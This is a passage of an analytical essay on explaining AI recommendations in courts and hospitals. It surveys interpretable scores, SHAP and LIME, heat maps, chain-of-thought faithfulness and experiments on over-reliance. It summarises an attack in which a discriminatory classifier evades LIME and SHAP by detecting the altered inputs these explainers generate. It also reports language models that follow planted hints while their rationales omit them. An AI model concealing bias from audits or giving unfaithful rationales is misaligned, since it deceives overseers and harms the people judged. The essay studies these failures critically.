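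None of this shows whether people defer more to a system because they cannot understand it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to two groups of doctors or judges, explain the system to only one group, and compare how many in each group followed it.

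## How a recommendation can be explained

A judge can calculate a short points-based score by hand and see exactly why it is high. Nobody can do this with a deep network or a language model, so developers add explanations meant to give users a similar understanding. Experiments show that these explanations can be wrong about what produced the output. To address this, some critics want courts and hospitals to use simpler models, while others would rather test the complex ones more thoroughly.

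### A score that a judge can work out

Suppose a court uses a risk score that starts at 20 points, adds 2 for each prior conviction and subtracts 0.5 for each year of age. A 22-year-old defendant with 4 prior convictions scores 20 + 8 − 11 = 17 points. The average defendant is 34, has 2 prior convictions and scores 20 + 4 − 17 = 7 points. The table shows where the extra 10 points come from.

| Factor | Defendant | Average | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
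|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 4 | 2 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Age | 22 | 34 | −12 | −0.5 | +6 |
| Total | | | | | +10 |

A factor's contribution is its weight times the defendant's difference from the average on that factor, so it depends partly on the group he is compared with. When he is compared with other 22-year-olds, his age contributes nothing, although his score is still 17.

A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would have changed the result. If the court labels every score above 13 as high risk, this defendant would have avoided the label at age 30, because his score would have been 4 points lower. He would also have avoided it with two fewer convictions. Both statements are true, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose between them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018)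 gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The applicant can act on this explanation by reducing the debt, but the defendant cannot change his age.

The points score is an interpretable model, meaning a person can follow its whole calculation. Explanations taken from it are faithful because they describe the calculation that produced the output. For a complex model, developers usually rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method or the system itself produces after the output.

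Counterfactuals are fairly easy to produce for complex models. A program tries altered versions of the case until the output changes, and anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the model on the altered case. But a counterfactual describes only one change and leaves out the rest of the calculation. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person and can depend on circumstances missing from the data.

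### Contributions in a complex model

Each factor's contribution is harder to define in a complex model, because the model may not give each factor a fixed weight. For example, youth might raise the estimated risk a great deal for someone with a long criminal record but hardly at all for someone without one.

Suppose a complex model estimates a 20% risk for the average defendant and 60% for the 22-year-old with 4 priors. Changing only the number of priors from the average to his raises the estimate to 25%, and changing only the age raises it to 35%. Changing priors first and age second therefore gives 5 points to priors and 35 to age. The opposite order gives 25 points to priors and 15 to age. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley method averages the two results, which gives 15 points to priors and 25 to age, adding up to the 40-point gap. For the simple score, the order makes no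 difference, and the method returns the same 4 and 6 points as the table.

The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to try, which passes a billion at 30 factors. SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, therefore estimates the values from a sample of the combinations.

LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show that both methods minimise an expression of the same form:

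Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, g is the simple one and x′ is an altered copy of the case. The term π(x′) weights each copy by its relation to the real case, and Ω(g) penalises complexity in g. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the real case and penalises g for every factor it uses, whereas SHAP bases π and Ω on game theory. For the points score, LIME should produce weights close to 2 and −0.5. For a complex model, its weights describe the model's behaviour only near the case being explained.

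Both methods run the model on people who do not exist, such as a 19-year-old with the criminal record of a 50-year-old. Slack and colleagues used this to make the methods produce misleading explanations. They used data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build a classifier that gave every African American defendant one prediction and everyone else the other. They then trained a second program to distinguish real defendants from altered copies. The combined system used race for the real defendants and a made-up factor unrelated to race for the copies.

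In every test case, LIME ranked the made-up factor as the most important one instead of race. In one example, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, while the weight on the made-up factor went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP no longer ranked race first in 84% of test cases, or 67% when the researchers used two made-up factors. SHAP did better because its contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several factors.

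This deliberate fraud shows that a regulator cannot rely on such explanations to catch a dishonest vendor. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads judges about an honestly built score. A much simpler check, comparing the outputs for real Black and white defendants, would have revealed the discrimination at once. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but it may not stop other attacks.

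### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For the points score, the gradient is the two weights, 2 and −0.5. A method called integrated gradients calculates a contribution for each of an image's thousands of pixels. It multiplies the difference between the pixel's value and its value in a baseline image by the average gradient on the way from the baseline to the real image. If the average defendant is the baseline, the same formula gives contributions of 4 points for priors and 6 for age.

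Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a classifier has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned weights remained. A map that reflects the training should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

Maps from two of the methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture and needs no training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In numerical terms, the map no longer separated evidence for the label from evidence against it, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. A radiologist might well find such a map convincing.

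In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn. Guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image. They compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same after the shuffling, it cannot have explained anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

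*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the first test depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it marked the right object and gave a visibly different map for an untrained network. The failure that Adebayo and colleagues found may therefore be weaker evidence against guided backpropagation in general than it first seemed. Some newer classifiers are designed to produce maps themselves, and in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) these maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights.

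Passing the test is a low standard, however, because it shows only that a map depends on the model. Nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Even an accurate map gives only a location. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. In a hospital, a bright patch over the lower left lung shows the doctor where to look, but not whether the classifier responded to a shadow, a rib or a fault in the image.

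### Similar past cases

A system can also justify its output by showing earlier cases with known diagnoses. This feels natural to doctors, who also reason from remembered cases. But the cases can mislead if a separate search program chooses them for features the classifier did not use. For example, the program might retrieve ten X-rays of pneumonia because they came from the same machine, while the classifier relied on other features.

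Chen, Li and colleagues, whose work Rudin describes, avoid this by making the comparison part of the classifier. During training, their network picks out typical parts of the images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these prototypes, and the weighted sum of the similarities determines the label. The prototypes are a faithful explanation because the network uses them to calculate the label. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer who sees two matching throats still doesn't know whether colour, texture or shape made them match.

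### Written rationales from language models

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, often as a chain of thought, which is a series of steps it produces before the conclusion. These rationales are easy to read, but they can be plausible without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines an explanation as plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people, and as faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output.

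Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the question that changes the answer, then checking whether the rationale mentions it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues found that models often based answers on a stereotype and justified them without mentioning the stereotype.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 medical exam questions with three commercial models released in 2025. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it about half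 the time, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

A doctor who typed such a hint herself would know it was there, but she might miss a mistaken diagnosis in a long referral letter she pasted in. The model might adopt that diagnosis and then defend it with symptoms from elsewhere in the letter. Afolabi and colleagues didn't test this, and a blunt hint may work partly because developers train these models to follow instructions.

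They also deleted from each question the words that one reasoning step had quoted, then asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hints provide, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same disease. A model could use all of them and still reach the same answer after losing one.

Many recent models produce long reasoning before a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the two parts in 12 models with publicly released weights. He searched both parts of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, looking for words connected with the hint.

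| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases. The share of "reasoning only" cases ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Results also varied with the kind of hint. When it was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time.

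These figures depend on the method of counting. Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for other reasons in thousands of words of reasoning, so the search may have overcounted mentions in the reasoning. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), 69.7% of the outputs counted as faithful under one classification method and 82.6% under another.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question this test, arguing that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They had three small models answer the same question many times. With a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With less obvious hints, such as a label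 hidden in the formatting, more attempts barely raised that chance. When they replaced entire rationales that had omitted the hint with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the written reasoning had played some part in producing them.

Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought as decoration, but it is less reassuring for a doctor, who normally reads one rationale rather than 16. If that rationale omits the factor that determined the diagnosis, it misleads her, whether philosophers call it false or incomplete.

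### The case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks trying to explain complex models is a mistake when the stakes are high. A perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones.

An explanation can match every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can come close to the scores without calculating them the way COMPAS does.

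Her alternative is to build a model that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS produced one from the Broward County data, and it predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

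A short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A defence lawyer can object to a rule that predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

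The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that simple models can match sophisticated machine learning, because COMPAS, as Rudin writes, would itself be interpretable if its owner published it. Her better evidence is that studies of many methods have found them about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, and that interpretable models did as well as complex ones in a 2018 credit-scoring competition.

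Rudin suggests this is because, where many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible for recidivism prediction, where the data are coarse and every instrument makes many mistakes. Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert time, and a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore proposes banning complex models from some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

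### Images and free text

Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to a mammogram. Prior convictions mean the same thing in every file, but the pixel in row 200 and column 340 may show a tumour in one image and healthy tissue in the next, so no scoring table could sensibly give it points. A doctor's free-text notes raise the same problem, since "no sign of cancer" and "sign of cancer" share most of their words. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* suggests that complex models may be popular for tasks with an enormous number of inputs, such as image recognition and genetic prediction, because people think they perform better.

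Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels makes no sense as an explanation and that interpretability is harder to define for images. She proposes prototype networks, which she reports are approximately as accurate as the networks they were built from. But her example is identifying birds, and a small difference in accuracy may matter in cancer screening. If a less interpretable classifier found even one more cancer per 1,000 women, many patients would prefer it.

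For risk scores based on age and criminal record, a court gives up little or no accuracy by demanding an interpretable model, and a vendor who claims otherwise should have to prove it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about images and free text, where a hospital may have to choose between a complex model and a less accurate interpretable one.

### Validation

A hospital that chooses the complex model doesn't have to depend on explanations of individual outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to make a system safe. This means testing the system on patients whose data wasn't used to train it, preferably at other hospitals, and comparing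 its outputs with what those patients turned out to have.

Outside researchers checked a sepsis program used at hundreds of American hospitals against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of every alert would not have revealed this to a doctor, because the missed patients never triggered an alert.

Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the view that doctors care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about understanding how the source produced it.

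Post hoc methods may have improved since 2021, and *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends them against their critics. But a 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds that they are unstable, reflect the model's workings with limited accuracy, and have not been validated enough in clinics.

Validation can also mislead, because an average can hide a group of patients for whom the system fails. Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of images from new scanners and 70% of those from an old one. If the old scanner supplies 5% of the images, overall accuracy is still about 95%. Separate figures for each scanner would reveal the problem, but someone would have to think to ask for them.

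Explanations can help developers decide what to check. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of equipment. She believes that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. A heat map with a bright patch over printed text is hard to misread, and developers can look through hundreds of maps for such patterns before the system is used on patients. Ghassemi supports this use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

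Validation offers less protection in court because of the selective labels problem. Good average accuracy also doesn't help a man whose file lists 4 prior convictions instead of 3. With the invented points score, his lawyer could show that the mistake added exactly 2 points to his total.

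## Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

In most experiments, explanations lead people to follow a system's advice more often, but not to reject more of its mistakes. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they let a person easily check the answer. Few explanations of a diagnosis do this, and an explanation of a risk score hardly can, because nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

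The claim that opacity causes over-reliance and that explanations cure it depends on four premises:

1. A person who cannot see the grounds for advice cannot tell good advice from bad.
2. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad defers to it.
3. An explanation lets the person tell good advice from bad.
4. People make use of an explanation when they have one.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the cause of over-reliance, and premises 3 and 4 concern the cure. Either pair could be false while the other is true. Explanations might help someone who over-relies for a reason other than opacity, such as haste, and they might do nothing for someone who over-relies because the system is opaque.

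### Judging advice without an explanation

People who know a subject can often recognise bad advice without seeing the reasoning behind it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

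When the diagnosis given with little or no reasoning was right, the radiologists' answers matched it in 81% to 90% of cases, depending on whether the few lines of text around it were also right. When it was wrong, their answers matched it in only 25% to 31% of cases. The radiologists had the scan and their training to judge the diagnosis by, and would have reached some of the right answers without it.

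Other evidence can serve the same purpose. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use each verdict or decide to do more research, and they could open the two documents the system had based it on. Those who received no explanation used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

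People with less information to judge by do much worse. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether the prices in online listings were reasonable. An AI system advised them and was right about 75% of the cars. Participants who saw no explanation followed its advice 70% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong.

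Premise 1 is therefore true only of people who have no good way to judge the answer itself. The doctors who treated the invented "Lyndsay syndrome" were in this position at first, because they knew nothing about the disease beyond the system's label. But a radiologist looking at a familiar kind of scan can usually judge the answer.

### Rejecting advice one cannot judge

People may also reject advice they cannot judge, which Premise 2 does not account for. Participants in the used-car experiment could barely tell right advice from wrong, yet they overrode the system in 30.5% of all decisions, and it had been right in about two-thirds of these cases. If they had always followed it, they would have been right about 75% of the cars. The four groups in the experiment scored between 61.8% and 66.9%.

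Doctors also discount good advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin diseases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. The physicians' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it, although the system was right about 79% of the time. With AI, their three choices included the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases. Many apparently listed the AI's suggestion but preferred another diagnosis.

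Opacity did not produce deference among judges in Pennsylvania, who ignored their sentencing tool, or among the lay people who sorted hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues, most of whom kept their own wrong answer when the advice was right.

Many people who want explanations in medicine worry that doctors will rely on AI too little rather than too much. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* reports that doctors are less likely to rely on a model when its reasoning is not transparent, especially if a decision has serious medical or legal consequences. On this view, the purpose of an explanation is to persuade doctors to use good advice. An explanation that makes them follow all advice more often would achieve this, but it would also make over-reliance worse. However, a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental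 Health Model*, found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

People sometimes defer because judging the advice is too hard. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 online participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it gave no explanation, participants accepted more of its wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which they could easily solve themselves. Premise 2 therefore describes one possible response to advice that is hard to judge, and whether people respond this way depends partly on how much work it would take to do without the advice.

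### Heat maps from biased models

In a large study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI system's errors. As background, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, had asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

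The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

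| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (the table's figures differ slightly because of rounding). This gain could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit from heat maps, but even a gain of 7 points would have left more than a third of the loss in place.

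*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy as evidence. Accuracy fell further without the heat maps, so they did no harm, although a reader could conclude otherwise from the figure alone.

The result is still discouraging, because the heat maps should have made the bias unusually easy to notice. The model that responded to age highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, that doctors would not use to diagnose pneumonia. According to Jabbour, explanations are difficult to use because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A bright patch over a collarbone shows where the model found something, but not that it was estimating the patient's age. A doctor might conclude that the map was slightly inaccurate and accept the diagnosis anyway.

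*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons, in which heat maps added little. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times and scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the system's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last gain was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the neurosurgeons always went through the three conditions in the same order.

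### Written explanations of skin images

A language model can give its reasons in words, so users might not have to interpret a coloured patch. Xu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that Nature Medicine published the study of both groups in August 2026.

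Each lay participant judged 12 images with and without AI, and the AI's prediction was correct for 10 of them. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Explanation | System right | System wrong |
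|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation was associated with a larger gain from right advice and a larger loss from wrong advice. If explanations had helped participants recognise errors, the losses would have been smaller. The written explanations had the largest effect on both gains and losses, and their extra loss from wrong advice was narrowly statistically significant.

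The written explanations increased the gain from right advice even when three dermatologists had rated them as inaccurate or uninformative, and their advantage over heat maps and similar images was clearest in these cases. The quality of the reasons therefore seems to have mattered less than their presence. When the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, for instance, GPT-4V described one half as not matching the other. This is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a dermatologist would know that harmless moles can look like this too.

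Overall, participants with written explanations improved the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction, because the system was right five times out of six. On the table's figures, written explanations add 4.8 points when the system is right and subtract 6.5 when it is wrong, so they help overall as long as the system is right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Someone who accepts a persuasive explanation of why a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread.

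Physicians, by contrast, improved by about 26 points with only the prediction and by about 18 with written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice, because it did not measurably lower their accuracy. But their experiment was a weak test of this. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only on cases a doctor would otherwise have diagnosed correctly, and these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time. Each received wrong advice about two or three images. If they would otherwise have been as accurate on those images as on the others, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 diagnoses from right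 to wrong across all 153 physicians, or about 11 for each kind of explanation.

A similar problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who seemed more deferential than the physicians. Xu and colleagues count participants as deferential if they answered correctly only on images where the system was right. This includes people who accept every suggestion, but also people who could not have diagnosed the images the system got wrong. This may also partly explain the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with.

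One clear benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with them (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can order a test or ask a dermatologist, which the experiment did not allow.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Of the clinical experiments, the one with radiologists provides the most support for explanations. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

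But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it had to reason step by step, diagnosing 80% of the patients correctly, compared with 75% when it gave only a brief answer. The radiologists in that group might have done better only because the advice was more accurate. To separate the two effects, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, and the advantage remained. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

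The radiologists' response to errors is more informative. The table compares their behaviour with that of the fact-checkers and car buyers. If explanations helped people judge advice, people would follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

| | Right advice followed, no explanation | Right advice followed, with explanation | Wrong advice followed, no explanation | Wrong advice followed, with explanation |
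|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | 90.1% | 90.8% | 30.6% | 30.4% |
| Fact-checkers (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% | 76.1% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Car buyers (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The radiologists' figures cover right diagnoses with sound reasoning and wrong diagnoses with faulty reasoning, and "no explanation" here means a brief answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists in both groups gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time, so the step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped them catch errors. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 did not misdiagnose the same patients in each format, and with step-by-step reasoning it misdiagnosed only four of the 20 patients.

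The list of five diagnoses made over-reliance worse. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases if the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80% if it was not. Doctors often draw up such lists to avoid settling on one disease too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list may have the opposite effect, because five diseases look like a complete set and discourage doctors from considering others. Explanations written by the same model can therefore have very different effects.

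Among the car buyers, the explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, but did not help them override wrong advice. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points because most of the advice was right. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two of the system's other verdicts on each car alongside the overall one, the first based only on its photographs and the second only on its technical details. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Participants nevertheless followed the advice more often when they saw that the verdicts agreed, while seeing them conflict made no difference.

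Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that step-by-step text resembles human thought and so encourages people to treat a language model as an authority. They want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. Their account fits the lay people who looked at skin images fairly well, but not the radiologists, who were no more likely to repeat the model's errors when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a brief answer. If people stopped asking for reasons, those who can assess the reasoning would also lose whatever help it gives them.

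Some evidence is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. But the review also lists this study among three that sometimes linked reliance to over-reliance or bias. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a benefit from AI assistance but no additional benefit from explanations. Premise 3 is therefore false of most explanations researchers have tested, though the exceptions follow a pattern.

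### Explanations that make checking easy

In the maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance. The system could highlight its path to the suggested exit, and whenever the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could check the answer by following the path, which was far quicker than solving a large maze.

The highlighted path made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, participants who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall than those who saw only the suggested exit. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

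Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against benefit when choosing whether to solve a problem themselves, check the system's answer, or accept it without checking. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the problem takes to solve gives them no new reason to check. This could account for many of the disappointing results elsewhere, and it fits Sánchez's suggestion that doctors benefit most from output they can check easily.

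Fok and Weld generalise this, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in an encyclopaedia that says so. That sentence is enough to verify the answer. But if the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader still has to finish the review to check. The system may have reported its grounds accurately, but the reviewer could go on to condemn the film.

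Even an inaccurate AI system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who can sort images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the system's explanations let her recognise every right answer, she can accept those and classify the other 90% of the images herself. Her expected accuracy is then 10% + (80% × 90%), or 82%, which is higher than either would achieve alone.

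To support their account, Fok and Weld compare 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer in 24 of them. People given AI advice and explanations outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people in only three of these 24, and in those three, people given the advice without explanations did too. In the other five tests, where people could verify the answer, people with advice and explanations outperformed both. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available. None of the five tests involved medicine or criminal justice, while the 24 include studies of sepsis treatment, pretrial detention and recidivism.

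On this account, an explanation's faithfulness matters less. A reason that the system made up afterwards may help a doctor decide whether a patient has cancer if it points to a finding she can confirm, while a faithful list of weights may not. Faithfulness still matters to developers and regulators, who want to know how a system will behave on future patients.

An explanation that does not let users verify the answer can still expose an obvious flaw. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer classifier that highlights something outside the lung. They expect this to help only rarely, for two reasons. A system can make a mistake for a plausible reason, as GPT-4V did with the unusual mole. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices the flaw may then reject a correct diagnosis or have to start again. The results with the biased pneumonia models suggest that doctors may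 also fail to recognise the flaw even when the explanation shows it.

The mazes were also an ideal case for spotting errors, because anyone can see that a path through a wall must be wrong. Wrong diagnoses are seldom so clearly wrong, because a patient with one disease often has several findings that fit another.

### Whether people use explanations

Premise 4 can fail even when an explanation contains everything a person needs. Some participants in the maze experiments received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions described the same kind of route as the highlighting, but these participants accepted wrong answers about as often as those who had no explanation, evidently because following dozens of written steps took too much effort.

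Over-reliance fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer. A doctor has far stronger reasons to get a diagnosis right, but she also has less time and many other patients. The experiments cannot show which of these would matter more in a hospital.

Doctors may not check advice even when checking is easy. In the Pakistani trial with planted errors, they could have exposed the false diagnosis of ALS by checking the patient's file for the muscle test it cited. Yet those who received flawed advice scored much lower overall.

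People can also use explanations in place of better information. In the fact-checking study, 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received written explanations. The explanations summarised the documents, so reading the summary instead was a reasonable way to save time, but it would be dangerous if the summary were wrong.

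Warren and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation for an AI system's verdicts. One justified the verdict, and the other described why the system was uncertain, for instance because its sources conflicted. They had expected the second kind to reduce over-reliance. Participants who received it accepted 32% of the wrong verdicts and 71% of the right ones, but neither rate differed significantly from those of the other groups.

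Participants said they based their decisions most often on the documents (68% of cases), followed by the explanations (52%). Those who trusted the system less tended to use the documents more, while those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations. Some participants compared the two and noticed when the explanation misrepresented a document, which is a better use of an explanation than reading it alone.

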